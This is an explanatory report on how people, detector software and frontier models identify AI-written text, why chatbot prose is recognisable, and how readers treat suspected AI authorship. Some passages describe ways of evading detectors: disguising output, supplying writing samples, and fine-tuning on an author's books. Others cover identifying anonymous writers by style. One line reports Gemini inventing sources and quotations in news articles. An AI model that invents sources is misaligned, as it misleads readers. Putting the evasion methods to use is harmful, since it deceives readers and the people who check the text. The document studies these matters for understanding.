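Feedback also corrected misplaced confidence. Without it, people made the most mistakes when they felt most certain, and they were right less than half the time when they chose the highest confidence rating. A few participants were wrong so consistently that they must have been following a bad rule. One common mistake was to assume that a person had written whichever passage was easier to read. Feedback weakened this habit but did not remove it.

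How often participants used AI did not predict their accuracy. This seems to contradict Russell and colleagues, but the question covered every kind of use, and 100 words is very little text for even an experienced editor to judge. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) also reports that seeing more AI and human text mixed together online does not improve detection, and may make AI text seem more human. These results suggest that practice helps mainly when people know which texts are by AI, as they always do when editing a chatbot's drafts but rarely do when reading suspicious comments.

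Experience with human writing alone seems to help less. Milička and colleagues describe a study in which novice teachers could not distinguish AI essays from those of students learning English. Experienced teachers did slightly better with good essays but not with weak ones, perhaps because they didn't expect AI to write badly. Both groups were overconfident.

Even 65% is too low to justify accusing anyone. But the trial lasted only one session, and people who got feedback for months might do much better.

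### What one verdict is worth on a forum

Russell's readers judged batches in which half of the articles were by AI. Suppose instead that readers with the same error rates look at 1,000 forum posts:

| AI share of posts | Reader | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Chance that a verdict of "AI" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Non-expert | 57 | 465 | 11% |
| 10% | Expert | 93 | 36 | 72% |
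| 50% | Non-expert | 284 | 259 | 52% |
| 50% | Expert | 464 | 20 | 96% |

If a tenth of the posts are by AI, a non-expert's flag raises the chance that a post is by AI only from 10% to 11%. An expert's flag raises it to 72%, which still means that more than a quarter of the expert's accusations are false. With the experts' average error rates from the four later batches, the chance falls to about 60%.

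The expert is much more reliable when they judge a post to be human. On the forum where AI writes a tenth of the posts, the expert would accept as human 864 human posts and only seven AI ones. A verdict of "human" would therefore be right 99% of the time, partly because most of the posts are human.

A vote among five experts would be more accurate, but 150 human articles are too few to show how accurate. The majority wrongly flagged none of them, but even if its real false positive rate were 2%, there would be about a 5% chance of that result. At that rate, a vote on the same forum would wrongly flag 18 human posts and correctly flag almost all of the 100 AI ones. A vote is also expensive, at around $14 per article, because the researchers paid each of the five readers about $2.82.

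### How detection software works

A detector converts a text into a score and labels the text AI-written if the score passes a threshold. Because LLMs write by choosing probable words, some detectors run the text through an LLM and calculate how probable each word was, given the words before it. More predictable text gets a higher AI score. Binoculars, a free detector, compares the results from two LLMs. Another, Fast-DetectGPT, makes many small changes to the wording and checks whether the original is more probable than the altered versions. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the commercial detector GPTZero measures how predictable the words are and how much this varies within the text, because people tend to write less uniformly than models.

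People can write predictably too. The University of Kentucky warns its teaching staff that detectors may flag some writers because they use common words and don't vary their phrasing much. A careful explanation of how to reset a router is likely to be predictable whoever writes it.

The other main approach is to train a program on texts whose origin is known. Pangram, a commercial detector, uses the same kind of neural network as an LLM, but one trained to classify texts rather than continue them. The developers first train it on large numbers of human and AI texts, then find human texts it still misclassifies as AI and train it again on those, along with newly generated text. This lets the network make finer distinctions than a list of suspicious words could. But the user gets only a label and a score, with little indication of what in the text caused them.

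The choice of threshold affects how often a detector misses AI text and how often it wrongly flags human text. Russell and colleagues ran Binoculars on their 300 articles at two recommended thresholds. The first caught 66.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the human ones. The more cautious threshold flagged no human articles but caught only 40% of the AI ones.

Of the detectors tested, only Pangram came close to the accuracy of the experts' vote. Its version trained on disguised AI text caught 99.3% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the human ones. GPTZero caught 85.3% and wrongly flagged 0.7%, but it caught fewer than half of the 30 disguised o1-pro articles. Binoculars caught only two of those 30, even at its more sensitive setting.

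### Tests by outsiders

Companies' own accuracy figures are hard to check because they often come from private data, so Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, along with a free detector. According to the University of Chicago Booth School of Business, all three commercial tools were reasonably good at recognising AI text in medium-length and long passages but were less accurate on passages of under 50 words. Many forum comments are shorter than that, such as "Great tip, this fixed the leak in my shower", which has nine words that anyone could have written.

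In July 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested the same three products on human writing, on AI text from a prompt of a few words, and on AI text that imitated a particular author. The Decoder reports that the detectors caught nearly all the text from short prompts but missed imitations far more often, and that scientific writing was the hardest to classify. Epoch AI counted only a verdict of "AI" as a success, so the "mixed" verdicts that Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return counted as misses, though a reader might reasonably treat them as warnings. Even so, a disguised post is more likely to escape detection than a chatbot's first answer pasted in unchanged.

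Writers who learned English as a second language have had particular reason to worry about detectors. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that the detectors of the time wrongly flagged more than 61% of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. Learners tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their writing more predictable. A more recent, large comparison of detectors with general-purpose models found much better results, at least for the strongest systems.

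### Asking a chatbot who wrote it

In May 2026 people accused a finalist for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many readers mocked the magazine for this, with some reason. When Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o their experts' guidebook and asked it to judge the 300 articles, it caught at best 78% of those written by AI, wrongly flagged 10.7% of those written by humans, and caught only one of the 30 disguised o1-pro articles.

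Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier models need only one text* that Granta was just a few months early. Three of them also co-wrote the 2025 study. Their paper, dated 1 December 2026, tested several frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available, on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including news, fiction, student essays and peer reviews. The models saw one document at a time and could not search the web. The researchers instructed them to list the features they had noticed, with quotations, and weigh the evidence before estimating how much of the text came from AI. An estimate of at least half counted as a verdict of "AI".

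Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts that AI had written entirely, the same share as Pangram's latest version. The researchers measured false positives on 9,687 English texts that they were confident people had written. Carbon flagged one of them, a rate of 0.01%, and Pangram flagged none. That difference is too small to show which is more accurate. On the imaginary forum where AI writes a tenth of the posts, a rate of 0.01% would mean one false accusation in about 11,000 posts.

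That rate may be too optimistic for new writing. The researchers also tested the models on news articles published after all the models had come out. Carbon flagged 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram classified as human. If all 812 were human-written and Carbon had the same error rate on the forum, it would wrongly flag between four and five of every 1,000 posts, and about 96% of accusations would be correct. Nobody could check who wrote the articles, so some of the flagged ones may have been written by AI.

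The low rate also applies only to English. The researchers left 2,002 human documents out of the calculation, mostly because they suspected that machine translation had affected texts in other languages. Judging by Carbon's score on all the human documents, it must have flagged roughly 30 to 40 of these. The flagged documents may have been partly machine-made, or Carbon may be less reliable in other languages.

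The results are encouraging for people who learned English later in life. The corpus included 657 essays by learners of English, and Carbon made only one mistake on the English texts, so it wrongly flagged at most one of those essays. But these are school-style essays, and the average document in the corpus was 751 words long, so the study doesn't show how well the models would do with a learner's two-sentence comment.

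One author works for Pangram Labs, which let the project use its detector for free, and another works for Google DeepMind. Pangram has no obvious interest in showing that general-purpose models can do its job, especially as GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, costs $27 per 1,000 documents and Pangram $376 at standard prices. The connection matters more for the test on recent news, which uses Pangram's verdicts as the correct answers and so can't detect errors that Carbon and Pangram share. An earlier evaluation supports the main finding. In September 2026, the company Vals AI found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could compete with commercial detectors on private writing samples.

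Models have very quickly become better at identifying whether a person or an AI wrote a text's prose. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o was correct 55% of the time, averaged over the four combinations of human and AI ideas and prose. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, reached 94%. A reader who tried this with a chatbot in 2024 would get much better results now with one of the best models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model whose weights anyone can download, wrongly flagged about 2% of the trusted English texts.

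### Judging the prose and the ideas separately

Desai and colleagues asked the models to judge separately who had supplied a text's ideas and who had written its prose, as Bao and colleagues had proposed. Ideas here include the claims, the events and their order. Gemini 4 Carbon's results show where the difficulty lies:

| Ideas | Prose | Documents | Correct about the prose | Correct about the ideas |
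|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 11,689 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| AI | AI | 16,149 | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| Human | AI | 8,539 | 81.3% | 98.0% |
| AI | Human | 50 | 100% | 62.0% |

When a model had written up or polished a person's ideas, Carbon classified the prose as human almost one time in five. Some of these texts contained very little AI prose. The researchers counted any text that had passed through an LLM as AI-written, and in the lightest version of one dataset the LLM had changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing, so the researchers did not score Pangram on these documents. The disagreement is partly about what "AI-written" should mean for mixed text, so a more accurate detector would not settle it.

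The last row covers AI-written stories that people retold in their own words. In one, about a lantern and a firefly, Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to AI because of the stock plot and closing moral, and the prose to a person because of slips such as "mistook greatness with size". Fable attributed the ideas correctly for 49 of the 50 stories, but the researchers ran it only on the smaller sample. Carbon did so for 31. Fifty short stories are too few to show how well any model would recognise a chatbot's arguments in, say, a human-written post about rent control.

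Even so, the 50 stories make up a quarter of the paper's main score for ideas, because the researchers weighted each combination equally. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90% on that measure, and IdeaLens, a detector that some of the same researchers had built for the purpose, scored 87%.

The models' explanations cite hedged claims as a sign of AI prose, openly stated themes and morals as a sign of AI ideas, and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. These are sensible clues, but people state morals too. The explanations may also leave out what decided the verdict. For fully human texts, 9.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations cited a date in the text as evidence that it was older than LLMs. Yet when the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, the model changed at most four of its verdicts on either prose or ideas, no more than when they reran the same prompt.

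Separate verdicts on ideas and prose are more useful than a single one to a reader who worries about a dictated post. "Human ideas, AI prose" describes how such a post was made, whereas "AI-written" could suggest that the person contributed nothing.

### Naming the person who wrote it

Desai and colleagues also gave the models human texts and asked who had written each one, without offering any names to choose from. One of the researchers had helped run the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and had access to 15,136 anonymous peer reviews by 3,342 people. The conference had never published the reviews, so the models could not have memorised them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. On a random sample of 2,000 reviews, its score rose from 55% to 76% when it also received the public list of the conference's reviewers.

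On Reddit, Fable identified the user behind 31% of recent comments. Its success depended heavily on how often the person had posted in that part of the site over the past year. It identified the user behind 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts, 13% for those with 1 to 50, and 2% for those with none. The pattern was the same in fiction, where Claude Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 92% of stories by writers it said it knew well, but none of the 91 stories by writers it didn't know.

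Voice can therefore identify a person very precisely, but only to a reader who already knows it, as the Amazon reviewer knew the gardening writer's. A frontier model has, in effect, regularly read thousands of people. It had little or nothing else by the unknown authors to compare their stories with, so its failure to identify them does not mean that they wrote without a voice.

Some of this success comes from the subject matter. In one test, Opus 5.5 had to name two researchers who worked on the problem a paper addressed. It included one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When it had the full text and had to say who wrote it, it was right for 76% of papers. The full text contains more of the authors' wording but also more of their ideas, so this test doesn't separate the two. In another test that comes closer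 to doing so, the researchers had Gemini rewrite a set of private reviews to keep the content but hide the style. The accuracy of two models fell from about 41% to about 15%, so much of what identified the reviewers was evidently their wording, though some of it was what they chose to say.

Writers are harder to identify from AI prose. Among published peer reviews from scientific journals, the models correctly named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of those that Pangram labelled AI-generated, while Opus 5.5 did so for 28% of the rest. This supports the complaint that readers get less sense of the individual when a chatbot does the writing.

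Fable's confidence was a useful guide to whether it was right. When its confidence was 25% or more, it had named the right person 87% of the time. That is accurate enough to threaten somebody's anonymity, but an employer who used these answers to find out who wrote a complaint would still accuse the wrong person about one time in eight.

If a genuine whistleblower has posted a lot online and writes an anonymous accusation in their own words, anyone who pastes it into a chatbot may be able to identify them. Having a model rewrite the accusation makes them harder to identify, but it also makes readers more likely to dismiss the post as AI-written and detectors more likely to flag it.

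## Why model prose is recognisable, and how well models imitate a person's voice

A whistleblower who has a model rewrite an accusation replaces their own style with one that millions of other people also use. This is assistant style, the default way chatbots learn to write in training. Researchers have tested some explanations of where it comes from, but others are still guesses.

### Why prediction is only part of the explanation

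An LLM learns to predict text, and common phrases are easier to predict than unusual ones. Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, a guide that volunteer editors maintain to help each other find undisclosed AI text, gives the example of a person who invented the first train-coupling device. Texts that praise famous people are more common than texts that mention such an invention, so a model may instead call the inventor "a revolutionary titan of industry", which is grander but less informative.

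Chatbots use some words more than people do partly because their settings, and the training they get after learning to predict text, favour more likely words. Prediction alone would not have this effect. Suppose people call a view "breathtaking" 20% of the time and use dozens of other words the rest of the time. A model that learned these proportions and picked words at random according to them would also write "breathtaking" 20% of the time, while a model that always picked the most likely word would write it every time. Chatbots usually fall in between.

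The best-known word that models overuse is "delve". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for others by comparing two lists. According to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, one list contained words that had suddenly become more common in scientific writing for no obvious reason, and the other contained words that ChatGPT used more often than people did in scientific abstracts. Juzek and Ward called words that appeared on both lists "focal words". They found no evidence that the texts models first learn from caused the overuse, which made later training a more likely cause.

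### What raters prefer

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on people's ratings. Usually, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second program learns to predict their choices and scores new answers, and the developers adjust the model so that its answers score higher. Raters compare answers on all sorts of subjects, often quickly, so this training probably favours a polite, orderly manner that few people dislike.

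A slight preference among raters could become a strong habit in the chatbot. If raters choose an answer containing "crucial" over an equally good one without it 55 times out of 100, the scoring program gives the answer with "crucial" slightly more points. The chatbot would then score highest by using the word at every opportunity, not just 55% of the time. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model from its original behaviour, so the habit need not become that extreme.

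Juzek and Ward tested the effect of ratings in a second paper, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after this kind of training to find words that the later version used more often. When they asked people to choose between versions of a text with and without such words, the participants systematically preferred the versions with them. This is good evidence that ratings can cause overuse. But the participants were stand-ins for the raters whom AI companies hire, and the companies do not publish those raters' choices.

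A popular explanation of "delve" goes further and suggests that raters may have passed their own usage on to ChatGPT. AI companies have hired raters in African countries, and "delve" is supposedly more common in Nigerian formal English than in British or American English. This remains conjecture until somebody shows that raters from those countries chose answers with "delve" more often than other raters did. In Juzek and Ward's first paper, participants also seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other focal words, so even the general explanation may not fit the most famous example.

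### The same default for everybody

People have favourite phrases too, but a chatbot's appear in the writing of everyone who uses it without asking for something else. *AI has a "tell" and humans can now spot it*, by sharmaashish, summarises a study in which researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers were variations on either "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". A reader can't infer much from one post that compares time to a river, but has some reason to suspect a common source after finding the comparison in a dozen posts by different people in a week.

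Individual models also have their own habits. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that researchers could use characteristic word choices to identify which model had written a text, with 97% accuracy. When the researchers tried to tell just two models apart themselves, they were right only 60% to 70% of the time. Scientific American suggests that using a word once may make a model more likely to use it again, but this too is conjecture.

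Desai and colleagues, who tested how well frontier models detect AI text, also asked models to name the company behind it. They had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their explanations give a picture of how the 2026 models write:

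| Models | Habits that the explanations mention |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Hedges its claims, points out gaps in the evidence, likes aphorisms |
| Anthropic's Claude | Treats opposing views charitably, uses dry humour, ends quietly |
| Google's Gemini | Piles up adjectives and clichés, invents sources and quotations in news articles |

These are models' opinions of models, so they are not independent measurements, but the three largely agreed with each other.

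They were much worse at recognising the other eight companies' models, and even Fable named the right company for only 35% of those texts. For two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, they attributed at least 89% of the texts to Claude. Anthropic has accused the makers of both models of training them on Claude's output, which would explain the resemblance. If so, a phrase that one company's raters liked can spread to another company's model even if no rater there chose it.

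### Four levels of tells

Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing takes its examples from real Wikipedia edits. It is advice, not policy, and it warns that people also write in most of the ways it describes, since models learned from human writing. The signs fall roughly into four levels: words, sentences, the structure of the text, and content. The following lines come from an invented article about allotments, in the style of a chatbot from about 2024.

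| Line | What the guide would lead a reader to notice | Level |
|---|---|---|
| **Legacy and Community Impact** | The heading has a capital on every main word and announces that the subject is important. | Structure |
| "The Harrow Lane Allotments stand as a vibrant green space in the heart of Milbury." | "Vibrant" and "in the heart of" are stock praise, and "stand as" replaces a simple "are". | Word, sentence |
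| "Established in 1974, the site is not just a place to grow vegetables, but a testament to local resilience." | The contrast corrects a mistake that no reader had made. "Testament" was a favourite word of early chatbots. | Sentence, word |
| "It features a pond, a toolshed and a seed library, highlighting its commitment to sustainability." | A list of three leads into an "-ing" phrase that interprets the facts without a source. | Sentence, content |
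| "Several regional media outlets have profiled the allotments." | The article mentions press coverage but not what the press reported. | Content |
| "Despite these successes, the site faces challenges, including limited funding." | Many generated articles use this formula near the end. | Structure |

Someone who rents a plot at Harrow Lane might have written: "Harrow Lane has 40 plots behind the bus depot. The council bought the field in 1974, and the bottom end still floods." The guide lists several signs of human writing, including plain uses of "is" and "has", ordinary verbs ("died" instead of "passed away"), qualifiers such as "perhaps", and definite claims such as "was the first".

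The guide cites a study which found that the use of "is" and "are" in academic writing fell by over 10% in 2023, having barely changed before. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 revise sentences from 10,000 abstracts, the revisions also contained fewer of these words. This makes it more likely that chatbots caused the fall, rather than a change in academic fashion.

The content tells are harder to remove than the others. An editor could delete "vibrant" and "testament" from the invented article in a few seconds, and it would still contain hardly anything about the allotments. According to the guide, editors should not treat the signs as the whole problem, because they can point to something worse. In one real example, an article on a restaurant in Adelaide said that ABC News coverage had mentioned it, "underscoring its role as a well-known late-night venue", and cited a reference that did not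 exist.

According to the guide, correct grammar, formal prose and a single "additionally" are poor evidence that AI wrote a text. The more useful signs aren't conclusive either, because people can produce them. Rodriguez Louro opened an article about AI writing with lines such as "It's not a fad", then revealed that a person had written them to imitate a chatbot.

### Excess words in 15 million abstracts

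Statisticians can estimate how many people a pandemic killed by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to words in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They collected 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, covering 2010 to 2024. For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it. They then extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to estimate its 2024 share without LLMs, and compared this with the actual share.

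"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" was already too common to multiply like that, but the share of abstracts using it was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. In 2024, 454 words were unusually frequent, compared with 190 in 2021, during the COVID pandemic. The pandemic words were nearly all about the subject, such as "respiratory". In 2024, 379 of the words were matters of style, such as "showcasing", and two thirds of those were verbs. A new research subject, such as a disease, would not explain the rise in style words.

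If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and LLMs are the reason, then LLMs must have processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. To get a better estimate, the researchers counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. The excess was 13.6 percentage points for a group of 291 less common words, and 13.4 for a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights". The researchers averaged the two and concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024, or about 200,000.

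The true share was probably higher, since an abstract processed by an LLM may contain none of these words. The estimates varied from about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom to about 20% for those from China and 41% for Chinese papers on computation. Part of the difference may come from editing, as native English speakers could be using LLMs just as often but deleting more of the words that sound odd.

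### From 13.5% to 89%

Three researchers from the same group have since found a way to estimate the true figure more closely. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, examined the full text of almost 1.2 million papers from 2017 to 2025. They explain the method using the word "these", which appeared in 50 of every 100 abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33 predicted by the earlier trend. The simple method would conclude that LLMs had processed at least 17 of the 100.

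But that leaves out the 33 abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway, some of which had presumably been through an LLM too. An LLM could only add the word to the 67 that would have lacked it. Since 17 of those 67 gained it, LLMs must have processed at least 25% of them, and probably a similar share of the 33. In general, if q is the actual share of texts with the word and p is the expected share, LLMs have processed at least (q − p) / (1 − p) of the texts.

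The researchers then looked for larger groups of words, such that almost any text an LLM had edited would contain at least one word from the group. Using these groups, they estimated that LLMs had helped with 68% of abstracts in December 2025, and with some part of 89% of papers. Their estimate for 2024 was 31% of abstracts, more than double the earlier minimum, though it came from a somewhat different collection of papers.

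The 89% includes any paper with signs of LLM use anywhere in its main text, even if the author asked for help with only a single paragraph. Among random 255-word passages, the researchers found signs of LLMs in 68% of those from discussion sections but only 32% of those from methods sections. The estimate also assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed its trend from before ChatGPT, which becomes less certain every year. Still, the estimate roughly agrees with a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of researchers said they used LLMs for help with writing.

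### Why a trend cannot convict one author

Kobak and colleagues point out that their method cannot identify individual abstracts. For example, if LLMs helped with 68% of abstracts in December 2025, the figures imply that "these" appeared in about 58% of the abstracts with AI help and 33% of those without. The likelihood ratio is less than 2, so finding "these" in an abstract would raise the chance that an LLM had helped only from 68% to 79%. Across a hundred thousand abstracts, however, the frequency of "these" is excellent evidence of LLM help, because the small amount of evidence from each abstract adds up.

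"Delves" is a much stronger clue. For every 28 abstracts that used it in 2024, the earlier trend predicted one, so LLMs may have been involved in the other 27. But if a journal alleged LLM use in 280 such abstracts, it would still be wrong about roughly ten, and the trend doesn't show which ten. It also doesn't show what the LLM did in the others. It may have invented the findings, or it may have only corrected the English in a report of real research.

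### How tells go out of date

Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing gives separate lists of typical words for different periods:

| Period | Leading OpenAI model | Some typical words |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | GPT-4 | delve, tapestry, testament, intricate |
| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o | align with, fostering, showcasing, vibrant |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | GPT-5 | emphasizing, enhance, highlighting |
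| From mid-2026 | GPT-6 | quietly, steady, dependable, matters |

The periods overlap, and the newest list is based on much less research than the oldest. But the use of "delve" began to decline in late 2024 and fell sharply in 2025.

Developers cause some of this turnover. The em dash became such a notorious sign of AI that OpenAI tried to make its later models use it less. The guide cites a July 2026 analysis by The Economist, which found that only Claude still used more em dashes than professional writers, while ChatGPT used fewer. The guide now lists the em dash as a historical sign. It also says that the newest models use more commas and full stops than people do, although other editors have marked that claim as needing a source.

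A sign of AI writing can disappear from new models while it is still spreading online. The Pew Research Center analysed 490,000 English web pages and found that em dashes rose from 4.2 per 10,000 words in mid-2023 to 11.2 at the start of 2026. Typical AI vocabulary had started to fall, from 28.2 per 10,000 words in mid-2025 to 26.0. Many people use older models, which may partly explain the delay. The counts don't show whether people or models wrote the dashes.

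Writers also react to the tells. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026) studies how people may change their language by avoiding words that others associate with machines. If people who write without chatbots stop using "delve", it becomes rarer in human writing and a better sign of AI. But chatbot users have more reason to avoid the word, and if they delete it from their drafts, fewer AI texts contain it and it becomes a less useful sign.

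People pick up chatbots' phrases, and researchers have found signs of this even in podcasts, where people speak without a chatbot's script. Holzwarth and colleagues cannot say whether absorbing or avoiding the words has the larger effect, but they think both effects are small and slow compared with the direct effect of LLMs. They also found that authors in countries where most people are not native English speakers used to write the marker words much less often than authors in English-speaking countries, but almost equally often by 2025. An editor can therefore no longer assume that such a word looks out of place in a paper from Taiwan, for example.

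In October 2026, the guide's most common signs included disclaimers about missing sources and vague claims that two things are connected. A newer chatbot might write of the allotments: "Public records of the site's early years are limited. It has been associated with wider local food efforts." This description no longer calls the site a vibrant green space, but it still doesn't mention that the field floods.

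### Asking for a particular style

The easiest way to get a different style from a model is to describe it. This works to some extent, but the default style tends to come back. According to Wikipedia's guide, models told to write like an encyclopedia often drift towards the language of a travel brochure, and some edits described as removing a promotional tone add one. Russell and colleagues gave o1-pro a guidebook of tells to avoid, but most of their experts still recognised its articles as machine-written.

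Avoiding tells doesn't by itself make a model sound like a particular person. A poster can ask for writing that is "dry, informal and a bit impatient", but that describes thousands of forum users. Most people would struggle to describe their own writing well enough for a stranger to imitate it, and may not know about habits their friends would notice at once.

### Supplying samples

A poster can also give the model some examples of the person's writing. *Catch Me If You Can? Not Yet* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested this with news articles, emails, blogs and forum posts by more than 400 ordinary writers. Each model produced more than 40,000 imitations. Programs then checked whether each imitation would pass as the writer's own work, how closely its style matched, and whether it looked AI-generated. The models came reasonably close in news and email but struggled with blogs and forums.

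Models imitated authors better in news reports than in forum posts, although casual writing looks easier to imitate. Much of a news report's style belongs to the genre, so any competent report will resemble the author's in some ways, while a forum post has fewer conventions for a model to follow. Using programs as judges made a test of this size possible, but a program may miss what a regular reader would notice, or object to something that no reader would.

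Epoch AI's test of detectors showed that giving a model samples of a person's writing can make its text harder to detect as AI. The text may still not sound like that person.

### Training a model on an author's books

The most thorough way to imitate an author's voice is to train a finished model further on that author's work. This makes the author's typical wording more probable and can weaken the assistant style the model learned earlier.

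Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, compared this method with ordinary prompting. Writers with graduate training in creative writing competed against ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. The judges were 28 experts and 131 other readers, who compared the passages in pairs without knowing which were AI-generated. The researchers then trained ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works and repeated the comparison. A follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), gives the experts' preferences as percentages:

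| | Instructions and samples only | After training on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| Experts preferred the AI passage | 17.3% | 62% |
| A leading detector flagged the AI passage | 97% | 3% |

The other readers had judged the AI passages much more favourably than the experts from the start, and their preferences also shifted towards AI after the models were trained. After the training, the experts preferred the AI passages more strongly when judging resemblance to the author (an odds ratio of 8.16, where 1 means no preference) than when judging the quality of the writing (1.87). Training a model and generating the passages cost a median of $81 per author.

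These results show that models can shed assistant style, but not that they write as well as the novelists, because the human writers in the comparison were also imitating someone else. A writer with a strong voice may be bad at imitating another's. The researchers also found that the training helped largely by removing clichés and other features of chatbot prose. Some of the experts may therefore have preferred a passage partly because it no longer sounded like ChatGPT, as well as because it sounded like the author.

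The method would probably not work as well for an ordinary forum member. A novelist with eight books of 90,000 words each provides 720,000 words to learn from, while somebody who has posted 500 comments of 60 words each provides only 30,000, many of them about whatever other people were discussing.

### Style and what an author notices

A 450-word passage has little plot for readers to judge. *StoryScope* (Russell and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written stories of about 5,000 words with stories that five models wrote from the same 10,272 prompts. It described each story by features of its storytelling, such as whether events happen in order and how openly the narrator states the theme. A program given only these features, and none of the wording, distinguished human from AI stories with a score of about 93%, on a measure that counts both missed AI stories and human stories mistaken for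 AI.

The AI stories explained their themes too much and tended to follow a single, tidy plot. People's stories moved around more in time, and their main characters more often made choices that were hard to call right or wrong. Desai and colleagues note that stories by different models also resembled each other in these respects. Changing a story's vocabulary would not remove these traits. The study did not test models trained on a single novelist, which might pick up some of that novelist's ways of telling a story as well as their sentence style.

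Even in a short post, a model can imitate a person's style without having the facts that person would report. Suppose a forum member who reviews hostels writes in lower case, says "anyway" a lot and always checks whether the fire door opens. A model given a few of the reviews can easily copy the lower case and the "anyway". Given enough of them, it may also learn to mention the fire door. But it hasn't been to the hostel, so unless somebody tells it whether the door opened, it can only leave that out or make it up.

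## How readers and writers behave once AI authorship is suspected

In experiments with ordinary emails, people hardly suspect AI unless somebody raises the possibility, despite the accusations on Amazon and the spread of "ai;dr". Once they believe that a chatbot wrote an email, though, they think much less of the person who sent it.

### Emails from Alex

In November 2024, Zhu and Molnar asked 647 Americans to imagine that someone called Alex had emailed them. Each participant read one of four emails: a thank-you letter from a close friend, an application to work as a nanny, a data analyst's cover letter, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all four, each about 230 words long. Neither the recruitment notice nor the instructions mentioned AI.

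One group rated Alex straight away. The researchers explained to everyone else what chatbots can do, and then told them one of three things about the email: Alex had written every word, a chatbot had written all of it, or it could be either. Participants rated Alex on ten qualities, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence. The researchers combined the ratings into a score on which 0 is about average and each point is roughly one standard deviation.

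| What participants knew about the email | Average rating of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

The gap in ratings between the email known to be written by a human and the one known to be written by AI was 1.69 standard deviations, very large for an experiment of this kind. People who knew nothing about the authorship rated Alex as highly as those who knew Alex had written every word.

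Raising the possibility that a chatbot wrote the email lowered the ratings only about a fifth as much as confirming it. If people averaged their impressions of a human-written and a chatbot-written email according to how likely each seemed, they put the chance that a chatbot wrote it at 19.4%. They may instead have given Alex the benefit of the doubt, because wrongly accusing a friend seems worse than being fooled.

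Zhu and Molnar consider even these ratings too generous, since 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But that 46% includes anyone who had used it for a single message, even just to correct the grammar. On average, participants had used AI for messages on 2.25 of the 14 days (16%), and presumably not for every message on those days. An estimate of 19.4% may have been reasonable for the chance, in 2024, that a chatbot had written a whole email. The people who heard nothing about AI are stronger evidence of naivety, because they made no allowance for it in their ratings.

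Readers who use AI themselves don't seem to judge messages very differently. In *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive*, Molnar describes two experiments with more than 1,300 participants in total. People who used AI at least every other day were slightly more forgiving when they knew that a chatbot had written the message, but they were no more suspicious than anyone else when they knew nothing about its authorship.

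Molnar adds that people may already be very suspicious in some settings, such as universities. Forums could be another such setting. Someone who has just seen three accusations of AI authorship in a thread is more like the participants who were told that the email could have been written by a person or an AI.

### When only some of the profiles are by AI

Suspicion also depends on what else people think they are reading. In 2019, before ChatGPT, Jakesch, French and colleagues asked people how trustworthy Airbnb hosts seemed from their profiles. Participants distrusted hosts whose profiles they thought AI had written, but only when they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect.

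One possible explanation is that guests learn nothing about a particular host from AI use if every host uses it. If only some do, a guest may wonder why a host who used AI didn't bother to write a few lines, or what the host wanted to hide. Most forums have both human-written and AI-written posts, so their readers are in the situation that produced distrust.

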